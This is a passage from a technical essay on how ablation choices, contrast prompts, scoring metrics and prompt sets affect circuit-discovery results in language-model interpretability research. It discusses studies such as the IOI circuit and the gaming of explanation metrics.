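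The disputed edge runs directly from the input to the head. It carries both the letter and its position, but the head uses only the position. At the third place in the example, the edge carries "z, position 3". If the analyst replaces this with the activation from another string, z, w, w, y, x, the edge carries "w, position 3". Only the letter changes, because the position is the same in every string. The output therefore stays correct, and resampled ablation leaves the edge out of the circuit.

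Replacing the activation with zeros also removes the position information. The head can no longer identify which letters came earlier, and the output becomes wrong. Under zero ablation, the edge therefore counts as part of the circuit.

Both circuits are correct. The larger one contains every connection the model needs to compute the proportion, and the smaller one contains the connections that carry information that varies between strings. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the analyst chooses an ablation.

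Confusing the two circuits can make a good method look bad. Conmy and colleagues tested three automated search methods against the larger circuit, although all three use or approximate resampling, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues later adapted two of the methods to ablate edges rather than nodes and compared all three with the smaller circuit. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

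Mean ablation could give either circuit, because averaging separately at each position would preserve the position, while averaging over all positions would blur it. An analyst who reports only "mean ablation" has not said which average was used.

### Comparisons in trained models

The IOI circuit scored systematically lower when Miller and colleagues replaced ablated activations with ones resampled from ABC prompts than when they used mean activations. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated edges.

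Spoofing is a likely reason, and its effect is easiest to see in another circuit that Miller and colleagues tested. The language model Pythia 2.8B has to complete sentences such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with football, basketball or baseball. The contrast prompt names a player of a different sport, such as Babe Ruth. When they replaced every activation with a mean, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they resampled every activation, it was never right, because the activations now pointed to the other player's sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but did much better under mean ablation. A score of 0% would be worse than guessing under mean ablation, but under resampling it can result from activations that supply a wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues, who proposed the circuit, only wanted to locate where the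 model recalls the fact, so the low score does not refute them.

Two sets of results on docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions, suggest that mean ablation isn't simply more lenient than resampling, so readers can't just discount scores obtained with it. In one, Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had found in a small four-layer model for naming a function's next argument. When they ablated edges, the circuit did significantly better under mean ablation than under resampling.

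*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports failures in the opposite direction. The method trains a small add-on to a model so that a behaviour relies on fewer edges, and it replaces each removed edge's activation with one from a corrupted prompt. With this replacement, the final docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B scored at least 0.97. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, below the 0.25 expected from guessing randomly among the four candidate arguments. A 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

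Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from unaltered models when those circuits left out a comparable share of the edges, so the sensitivity may not come from training that fitted the circuits to a single ablation type. Circuits that held up under other ablation rules generally kept most of the graph, which makes sense because a smaller circuit leaves more of the model's activity for the ablation to supply. The Llama circuit that held up kept 5.7% of its model's edges, compared with 1.8% and 2.5% for the two that failed, although three circuits are too few to establish a pattern.

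Ablation type also affects which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran the same search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with three replacement rules. For a task in which the model has to continue a date range with a later year, the results were:

| Replacement during the search | Edges in the circuit | Circuit error | Jaccard overlap with the single-mean circuit |
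|---|---|---|---|
| Single mean over all positions | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Activation from a corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Separate mean for each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, and Jaccard overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The overlap of 0.57 implies that all 16 edges of the second circuit also appear in the first, so the two differ only mildly, in how many edges they include. The circuits from the two versions of mean ablation differ much more. They share only 14 edges, and one has twice the error of the other. Overlaps were lower still on the IOI task, but none of those circuits explained much, since they had only six or seven edges and their answers differed from the full model's on about 70% to 80% of prompts.

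The sharpest disagreement between zero ablation and resampling comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and reduced the logit difference by 24% on ten new ones. Most readers would probably take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

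But replacing the same neurons' activations with either their values from other capital questions or a mean changed the logit difference by 1% or less, because the activations were almost the same on every question. The median activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and typically deviated by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on other questions. A signal that varies so little cannot indicate whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm. As in X-Proportion, zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and resampling restored it.

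The two types sometimes agree. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-1.7B questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The logit difference was between the final answer, Scar, and the intermediate one, Simba. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced it by a median of 131%, enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer, and replacing their activations with values from a different question reduced it by 137%. These neurons' activations apparently did vary with the question. The estimates come from only 11 questions and have wide margins of error, but they show that a researcher can't predict from the ablation types alone whether their results will agree.

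### Contrast prompts

An analyst who has settled on a rule still has to choose the contrast prompts. Méloux and colleagues write a component's score as an indirect effect, the part of an input's effect on the output that passes through that component:

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(x, M(x_{\text{corr}}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y(x, M(x))\right]$$

Here $e$ is the component or edge, $x$ is the clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt, and $M(x)$ is the activation of $e$ on prompt $x$. $Y(x, m)$ is the model's score, such as a logit difference, on $x$ when the analyst fixes the activation of $e$ at $m$. The first term comes from the patched run and the second from the clean run.

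The formula includes the corrupted prompt, so a component's score depends on which corrupted prompt the analyst chooses. Suppose a component records which city a landmark is in, and the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching changes the component's activation from Paris to Rome, and the logit difference might fall by 3, so $S = -3$. If the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", the activation is the same in both runs, so $S = 0$. Both calculations are correct, but the component looks essential in the first experiment and irrelevant in the second.

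Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Across pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. Both prompts changed from pair to pair, so this variation can't be attributed to the choice of corrupted prompt alone.

Zhang and Nanda did isolate it by comparing two ways of corrupting the same clean prompts. The first swaps the key words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. The second adds random noise to the vectors that encode the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Zhang and Nanda then patched clean activations into each corrupted run.

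For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the MLP blocks in windows of neighbouring layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped words instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues had used the same kind of noise and concluded that models recall facts in early-to-middle MLP layers. An analyst who used only noise would have much stronger evidence for a localised memory than one who used only swaps.

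On the IOI task, the two corruptions picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they scored by the probability of the right answer, swapping names detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Adding noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads, but it also detected a duplicate token head that swapping had missed. Every detected head belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but an analyst relying on either corruption alone would have missed at least two of the three name movers.

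Noise also made head 10 in the first layer appear to hurt performance, although it helps the model notice a repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that this head normally attends from the second mention of a name to the first, and that noise largely destroyed this pattern. They take this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms by giving its layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. They recommend swapping words instead, but do not call the results from noise illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping words gave a more concentrated effect than noise did.

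The number of contrast prompts also matters. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. A plausible explanation is that a mean over seven prompts still contains traces of particular names, which a larger mean dilutes. A mean over one prompt is just a resampled activation, with that prompt's names intact, so this explanation would also fit the finding that resampling gives lower scores than mean ablation.

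Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs to GPT-2 small by adding noise at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and ran the circuit search at each. They measured instability as the standard deviation of the Jaccard overlap between circuits, divided by the mean overlap. Instability peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. They conclude that the circuit depends on the size of the disturbance, since the components that respond to a small change in the input may differ from those that respond to a large one. The peak is somewhat indirect evidence for this, because it only shows where the overlaps were most erratic. A direct test would compare the circuits found at a low amplitude with those found at a high one. Still, an analyst who happened to pick 0.2 would have had less reason to trust any single circuit than one who picked 0.01 or 5, and no obvious way of knowing this.

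### Does the ablation define the question?

A defender of circuit explanations can accept all these results and argue that they reveal no fault, because changing the ablation changes the question, and different questions should have different answers. Miller and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the ablation "partly determines the task". Some software already works this way. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other AI models, lists the question that each direction of patching answers and suggests zero ablation when no contrast pair is available.

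The reply works for X-Proportion, where an analyst can state both questions without mentioning any result and check each answer against the program. It also works fairly well for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how the model picks the right name, assuming that a name comes next. Their reasons for averaging over ABC prompts follow from that question and would have been just as good if the score had been lower. Using only about seven prompts per template probably reduced their score, which is evidence against a search for the most flattering setting. The claim that 26 heads recover 87% of the logit difference while the other heads stay at their ABC means is true regardless of the result under zero ablation.

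The reply succeeds only if the analyst fixes the question before seeing the scores and states the claim relative to it. If the analyst tries several ablations and keeps the best, a false explanation is as likely to pass as before, because each ablation type corresponds to some question and the analyst can always name that question afterwards. Worse, if every conflicting result is treated as addressing a different question, no other ablation could count as evidence against the circuit.

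The second condition is easy to violate without noticing. A paper's results can say "These heads recover 87% when the others stay at their ABC means," while its abstract says "GPT-2 small does the task with these heads." The broader claim implies that the circuit should hold up under other reasonable ablations, which evidence from one ablation does not support. In Yavuz's first experiment, zeroing the 12 neurons supports the claim that the model's answer depends on them staying near their usual level. The claim that they store facts about capitals predicts that replacing their values with values from other questions should also disrupt the answer, but it did not.

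Some changes to an ablation do not change the question an analyst is asking. Means over seven and over a hundred ABC prompts estimate the same quantity, so if they give different scores, at least one is a poor estimate. Noise amplitude is a less clear case. Méloux and colleagues argue that analysts who use small disturbances are asking a different question from those who use large ones, but few analysts could say in advance why their question requires an amplitude of 0.2 rather than 0.1.

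Li and Janson hold that analysts who measure a component's importance are all asking how well the model could have done without it. In their view, optimal ablation measures this, and the extra damage from zero ablation or resampling is error. Miller and colleagues argue instead that there is often no single correct method, which seems right here. A fitted constant can supply the information that a name comes next, just as a mean over ABC prompts does. Optimal ablation would then leave the mechanism that produces this information out of the circuit, even if the analyst wanted to find it.

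Zero ablation may still be a poor way to find the mechanism that signals that a name comes next. Zeroing the neurons Yavuz studied moved them about 20 times further from their usual values than they normally vary, so the result may partly reflect how the model behaves in a state it never enters. An analyst who wants to include the mechanism could instead substitute activations from contrast prompts in which a verb or a place comes next. This would remove the signal for a name while keeping activations closer to their normal range. If an edge mattered under zero ablation but not under this broader baseline, spoofing would be the likelier explanation.

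## How agreement with the full model is scored

Once an analyst has chosen what replaces the ablated parts, each prompt gives two sets of logits, one from the full model and one from the circuit. GPT-2 small assigns a logit to each of about 50,000 tokens, so the analyst needs a metric that reduces the comparison to one number per prompt, and then a way of averaging over prompts. Both steps discard information, so a circuit can differ from the model in ways the score doesn't reflect.

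### The main metrics

| Metric | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference recovered | The circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's | Every token except the right answer and one wrong answer |
| Probability | The probability that the circuit gives the right answer | Which other tokens gain or lose; harmful components, when the probability is already near zero |
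| Accuracy | The share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer | How narrow the preference is; whether the circuit and the model fail on the same prompts |
| KL divergence | The gap between the two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary | Which tokens the gap comes from |
| Sufficiency | How well the model does with the circuit alone | Superfluous parts |
| Comprehensiveness | How much the model loses without the circuit | Superfluous parts, and often missing ones |

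A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The sum cancels when two tokens are compared, so

$$\text{logit}(\text{right}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{wrong})}$$

GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI task therefore corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". A model has this logit difference if it gives the two names probabilities of 49% and 1.4%, but also if it gives them 0.49% and 0.014% and predicts "the" as the next word. A circuit that behaved like the second model would recover 100% of the logit difference, although it would almost never produce either name.

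Probability would expose that circuit, but it cannot fall below zero. Suppose the right answer has 0.1% probability in a corrupted run. Patching in a component that works against the right answer, such as a negative name mover, can lower this by at most 0.1 percentage points, which looks like no effect, whereas the logit difference can keep falling. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda argue that probability can overlook negative components.

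They also found that where they located factual recall depended on the metric. When they restored MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, the last token of the subject's name had more weight under probability than under logit difference. They expressed this as a ratio, which was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference when they corrupted prompts by swapping words, and 1.74 and 0.77, respectively, when they added noise.

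Accuracy counts each prompt only as right or wrong. On IOI, a circuit that puts "Mary" ahead by 0.01 scores the same as one that puts "Mary" ahead by 3.56. Two circuits can also have the same accuracy but succeed on different prompts. In Mahale's grid of specifications, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.015. Many of those circuits were barely better than guessing, which would produce a kappa near zero anyway, but kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the circuit sizes where accuracy reached about 95%.

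KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) takes in the whole vocabulary. With $P_M(t)$ and $P_C(t)$ for the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token $t$, it is

$$D_{KL}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_t P_M(t) \ln \frac{P_M(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The circuit that expected "the" would have a divergence of about 2 or more. But the divergence can be small even when a circuit fails the task completely, if the task involves improbable tokens. Suppose the full model assigns a probability of 2% to the right answer and 1% to the wrong one, and the circuit swaps those two probabilities but matches the model on every other token. The divergence is only 0.007, while the logit difference changes from 0.69 to −0.69.

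Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from research on explanations that highlight words in a model's input, but analysts also apply them to circuits. One can be much easier to satisfy than the other. Mahale accepted a circuit only if it reached a threshold set relative to the metric in use. The share of specifications that yielded no acceptable circuit was 0.3% under comprehensiveness, 63.0% under KL divergence, 67.9% under logit difference and 77.9% under sufficiency. An analyst free to choose among the four metrics could nearly always have reported a circuit that passed.

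### Averaging over prompts

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The analyst can average first and then divide, or divide first and then average:

$$\frac{3 + 1}{4 + 0.5} \approx 89\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{0.5}\right) = 137.5\%$$

The methods differ in how they weight the prompts. The circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second. The average of ratios counts the two equally, so the circuit overshoots the model. The ratio of averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first counts eight times as much as the second and the circuit falls a little short. Readers can't tell from either figure that the circuit falls short on one prompt and overshoots on the other.

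Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% as a ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues recalculated the IOI circuit's score as an average of ratios, it was substantially higher, and on a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators are the likely cause. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%. The ratio of averages is much less sensitive to such prompts, which is a good reason to prefer it.

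The spread extends beyond a few outliers. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points (the interquartile range). They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They also found high variation between prompts for the docstring circuit when they scored it by the probability of the right answer.

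Errors in opposite directions can cancel when scores are averaged across prompts. For example, if the full model's logit difference is 3 on each of four prompts and a circuit's is 7, 7, −1 and −1, the circuit recovers 233% on two prompts and −33% on the other two. The circuit's average is 3, so it recovers 100% by either method of averaging, even though it gives the wrong name a higher logit on half the prompts. Averaging the absolute gaps would prevent this, giving an average gap of 4, which is larger than the logit difference the circuit was supposed to reproduce.

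Miller and colleagues argue that a wide spread in scores is evidence against a circuit, because the analyst or the search algorithm may have been partly balancing scores far above 100% against scores below zero. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. Some spread is compatible with a good explanation, since a circuit that leaves out minor components will presumably be somewhat off on every prompt. But an explanation of how the model picks a name should account for the prompts where the circuit picks the other name.

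### Maximising a score and matching it

A score above 100% raises the question of whether a circuit should do the task as well as possible or only as well as the model does. Explaining the model requires matching it, but Conmy and colleagues had trouble with both aims when they automated the search with logit difference as the metric. Their algorithm, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that have little effect on a chosen metric. In one run of an early version that maximised logit difference on IOI, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the target was about 3.55.

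Matching makes the value of an edge depend on when the algorithm reaches it. Suppose removing a useful edge lowers the logit difference by 1. If the subgraph's logit difference is 5.0, removing the edge brings it closer to the target, to 4.0, so the algorithm discards the edge. If it is 3.0, removal takes it further from the target, to 2.0, and the algorithm keeps the edge. The circuit therefore depends partly on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges, which has nothing to do with the model's computation.

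KL divergence avoids this problem because a smaller value always means a closer match. Conmy and colleagues called it the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried, and used it to recover several circuits that other researchers had found with other metrics. It worked less well on the docstring task, and they warned against general conclusions because tasks vary and analysts make many other choices.

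### Matching the whole output or only the task

The breadth of the metric also affects how many different circuits can satisfy it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Edge Pruning, a search method that puts an adjustable weight on every edge and uses gradient descent to push most of the weights to zero. The method involves randomness, so different seeds can lead to different circuits in the same model.

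Edge Pruning originally minimised the KL divergence from the full model. Chen and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with that objective and with a task-only loss, which rewards the circuit only for answering the task correctly.

| Task | Target | Minimum overlap between seeds | Edges in every circuit | Average edges per circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Whole output | 0.340 | 226 | 498.5 | 96.95% |
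| IOI | Task only | 0.064 | 35 | 319.8 | 98.65% |
| Docstring | Whole output | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,427.5 | 88.25% |
| Docstring | Task only | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749.0 | 99.75% |

Overlap here means Jaccard overlap, so on IOI the two least similar circuits from the task-only loss shared about 6% of the edges found in either. An analyst who ran the search once would have had a circuit with 98.65% accuracy and no sign that another seed would have given an almost entirely different one. The less reproducible circuits also had higher accuracy.

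The circuits that matched the whole output were also larger, and larger sets of edges overlap more by chance, but chance overlap explains little of the gap on IOI. Two random sets of 320 edges from the roughly 32,500 in GPT-2 small would have an expected overlap of about 0.005, and two sets of 500 would have about 0.008.

A looser target admits more circuits because it depends on less of their output. Chen and colleagues make part of this argument precise using the margin, the gap between the model's top two logits. If the margin is at least $\gamma$ and a circuit changes no logit by $\gamma/2$ or more, the top answer stays the same. For example, on an IOI prompt with a logit difference of 3.56, the circuit could lower the logit for "Mary" by 1.7, raise the one for "John" by 1.7, and still count as correct. Every circuit within those limits has perfect accuracy, whereas a KL divergence of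 zero requires the circuit to reproduce all 50,000 or so probabilities.

The task-only loss is somewhat stricter than accuracy because it rewards confidence as well, but it still constrains only the answers that matter to the task. The number of candidate circuits is also enormous. Chen and colleagues assume that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. Under this assumption, which real transformers satisfy only approximately, there are far more possible sets of edges than distinguishable sums, so some very different sets must have nearly the same effect.

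Matching the whole output does not necessarily find the true circuit. Chen and colleagues suspect that it keeps edges that preserve the model's general output but have little to do with the task. If so, the circuits found with different seeds agree partly because they all retain the same machinery for grammar and word frequency. The docstring results are consistent with this, since the circuits that matched the whole output had nearly twice as many edges and were less accurate. Someone studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names may reasonably not care whether a circuit also reproduces the probability of "the".

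Low overlap does not prove that the circuits compute different things. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits differed in structure but largely worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

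### Raising a score without improving the explanation

In the examples so far, a score gives an incomplete account of a circuit. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that scores can rise dramatically when the explanation has not changed at all. They studied text classifiers built on BERT, an older language model, with explanations that highlight the 10% of input tokens that supposedly matter most. For an input $x$, a predicted label $\hat{y}$, an explanation $\hat{e}$ and the model's confidence $f$, they define

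$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e}) - f(\hat{y} \mid x) \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus \hat{e})$$

where $x \setminus \hat{e}$ is the input without the highlighted tokens. Higher is better for both. If the confidence on the original input is $c$, sufficiency can reach at most $1 - c$ and comprehensiveness at most $c$, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

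Both metrics require running the classifier on mutilated text, which is easy to tell apart from an ordinary review. Hsia and colleagues exploited this with a wrapper around the classifier:

1. A second model, the case detector, judges whether the input is an original text, the highlighted tokens alone, or a text with the highlighted tokens missing.
2. If the text is original, the wrapper returns the classifier's normal output.
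3. If it consists of highlighted tokens, the wrapper returns 100% confidence in the label they support.
4. If the highlighted tokens are missing, the wrapper returns 0% confidence in that label.

On movie reviews, the task score stayed at 92.4 throughout, while the explanation scores changed. The explanation methods pick tokens by the model's attention weights, by gradients, by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near the input (LIME), or at random.

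| Method | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Sufficiency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

Random highlighting with the wrapper beat every real method without it. On two other datasets, the wrapper lowered the task score by up to 1.5 points, probably because the detector misclassified some original texts as mutilated.

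Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a metric meant to resist such problems, which scores highlighted tokens with a separate model trained on randomly masked text. Using only the classifier's prediction, and nothing else about the classifier, they highlighted the ten tokens most typical of the predicted label in the training data. The separate model recovered the right label from those tokens 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass the test.

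A circuit analyst normally studies a model without adding a wrapper, so these results do not show that published circuits have inflated scores. But they do undermine the inference that a circuit with a high score is a good explanation. Circuit metrics also depend on runs with most of the network ablated, and behaviour in those runs need not reflect what happens in a normal run. An analyst or algorithm that selects edges by their scores in ablated runs could exploit this difference by accident.

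Later work has extended the criticism and proposed repairs. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which concerns models' explanations of their own answers, defines a metric as $\alpha$-gameable if some model can score at least $\alpha$ on average, given enough data, with explanations that are statistically independent of what influenced its answers. The counterfactual test, a standard metric, checks whether an explanation mentions a change to the input that altered the answer. It is 1-gameable on every dataset because an explanation that mentions everything always passes. The nearest equivalent for a circuit is to include every edge, which guarantees recovering 100% of the full model's logit difference.

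*Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. In simple linear models, where the true importance of each input is known, perfect explanations get different scores in different models. The paper proposes rescaling each model's scores by the lowest and highest values possible for that model. Both metrics average over explanations of several lengths, much as some circuit benchmarks average over circuits of many sizes.

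*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) instead divides each score by the score of a random explanation. On Hsia and colleagues' movie reviews, this division would reveal the wrapper's effect. Attention's comprehensiveness was roughly 18 times the random score before the wrapper and only 1.4 times afterwards, because the wrapper raised the random score just as much.

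### Several metrics at once

Analysts can catch many of the failures above by reporting several metrics, which Conmy and colleagues note earlier circuit projects had already done. Measuring accuracy exposes the circuit whose errors cancel, and measuring probability exposes the one that predicts "the" instead of a name.

Sometimes a second metric simply confirms the first. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) looks for the circuits through which adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses a request. The main metric was logit difference, and the check was a directional KL divergence:

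$$m(x') = D_{KL}(P_{x^*} \,\|\, P_{x'}) - D_{KL}(P_x \,\|\, P_{x'})$$

Here $P_{x'}$ is the output of the patched run, $P_x$ that of the clean run with the vector added, and $P_{x^*}$ that of the contrasting run. The value rises as the patched output moves away from the contrasting run's output and towards the clean run's. The two metrics' results differed only marginally, so those findings are unlikely to depend on looking at just two tokens.

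Using several metrics makes a false explanation less likely to pass if the analyst requires the circuit to pass all of them. Reporting whichever metric the circuit passes makes a false explanation more likely to pass, just as choosing among specifications does. If four metrics were independent and a false explanation had a 0.1 chance of passing each, it would pass all four with probability 0.0001. Real metrics are not independent, since analysts usually calculate them from the same ablated runs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

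Metrics can also share a weakness. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency together in most of their comparisons, so an analyst who reported both would have taken the second score as further reassurance. A poor choice of ablation could likewise distort the logit difference, accuracy and KL divergence all at once. When metrics disagree, the analyst still has to decide which one matters for the claim, and that decision constrains them only if they make it before seeing the scores. Agreeing on a standard metric would not settle the matter either. The metric was the largest single influence on the claims that Mahale derived from circuits, but most of the disagreement remained when he held it fixed.

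## Which prompts stand for the behaviour

The claim that 26 heads in GPT-2 small identify the indirect object rests on 15 sentence templates. Wang and colleagues' prompts all mention people by one-token names and stop just before the recipient's name. They leave out many other ways of expressing an indirect object in English, such as putting it before the thing given ("John gave Mary a drink") or using a description instead of a name ("John sent a letter to his sister"). The scores support a claim about prompts like the ones tested, and extending it to indirect objects in general would take more evidence.

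### Rules that fit the same prompts

Prompts can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answer on all of them. Several simple rules would get some or all IOI prompts right:

| Rule | ABBA prompt | BABA prompt | ABBA prompt plus "Mary had a good day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the name that comes first | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Choose the name that comes second | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
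| Choose the name that occurs less often | Right | Right | Tie |
| Choose the person who isn't the giver | Right | Right | Right |

An analyst who used only ABBA prompts could mistake a circuit that picks the first name for one that identifies the indirect object. Mixing the two name orders rules that out, but a circuit that counts names would still give the right answer. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm is close to counting, since it discards the name that occurs twice and ignores grammar. But when they repeated the correct name as well, the model still gave it a higher probability than the other name on most prompts, so the model must use something besides a count.

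### The three-edge circuit

A much smaller IOI circuit can solve most of the standard prompts. Chen and colleagues repeatedly searched GPT-2 small for circuits, setting the removed edges to zero and penalising each search for reusing edges from earlier ones. Eleven edges still appeared in all 20 circuits. On their own, these edges ranked the right name above the wrong one on over 90% of IOI prompts. Chen and colleagues then searched exhaustively for the smallest subset that still worked, and found three edges with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

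The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. No edge supplies the head's queries or keys, so it presumably attends to all positions equally. Wang and colleagues classed this head as a negative name mover, meaning that it lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With its attention spread evenly over "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would lower the score of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead.

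This account is inferred from the wiring, not shown by experiment. If it is right, the circuit succeeds by counting names, and repeating Mary's name would make it fail. Its success would also depend on a head that, in Wang and colleagues' explanation, works against the right answer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the three edges seem essential only if IOI counts as a single task. When they removed the edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, and when they prohibited the edges during the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they searched for ABBA and BABA circuits separately, still without the edges, they found accurate circuits that used less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

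Another possible reading is that the three edges are unnecessary only because splitting the prompts by order makes the task easier. The correct answer is always the first name on ABBA prompts and the second on BABA prompts, so a search restricted to one order could find a circuit that relies on position alone. Running the ABBA circuit on BABA prompts would help to settle this, because a circuit that relied on position would give the wrong name.

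Chen and colleagues also removed the edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which is good evidence that no single edge is necessary. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. This is puzzling, because removing one edge already breaks the chain, so removing another should make little further difference. The edges may have effects outside the chain, but head 7 is so late in the network that few other components could carry those effects. An independent replication would be useful.

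The order of names affects the original 26-head circuit too. Miller and colleagues found that it recovered systematically more of the logit difference on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, so its overall score depends on the mix. As a hypothetical example, suppose a circuit recovers 100% on BABA prompts and 74% on ABBA prompts, and the full model's logit difference is the same on both. An even mix gives 87%, and a set with four BABA prompts for every ABBA prompt gives about 95%. An analyst could therefore raise the score without changing the circuit or the ablation.

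### Resampling, rewording and new cases

An analyst can vary a prompt set in three ways. Resampling draws another set from the same source, which shows how much the circuit depends on the particular prompts sampled. Rewording keeps the underlying problem but changes the rest of the sentence, which shows whether the circuit depends on the wording. Moving to new cases, such as indirect objects that aren't names, tests whether the explanation applies beyond the original problems. A circuit could easily hold up under resampling but fail on new cases.

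Resampling matters because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. Even in Méloux and colleagues' exact scores, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. Computing exact scores takes two runs of the model for every edge and every prompt, or over six million runs for about 32,000 edges and 100 prompts. Analysts therefore often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the scores at once from gradients, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each activation. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

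Averaging over prompts reduces this noise but may not remove enough of it. With 100 prompts, the standard error of an edge's average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 20% if the standard deviation is twice the mean. The search keeps edges above a cut-off, so changing the set of prompts can add or remove an edge near the cut-off.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that draws prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some prompts appear several times and others not at all, so a set drawn from 100 prompts contains about 63 different ones on average. The researchers made 100 of these sets, used a refined version of EAP to find a circuit for each, and compared the results with circuits from newly generated datasets and from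 paraphrased prompts. The last column below averages their results over the five combinations of model and task tested in all three ways.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard overlap | Average circuit error | Overlap on the five shared combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
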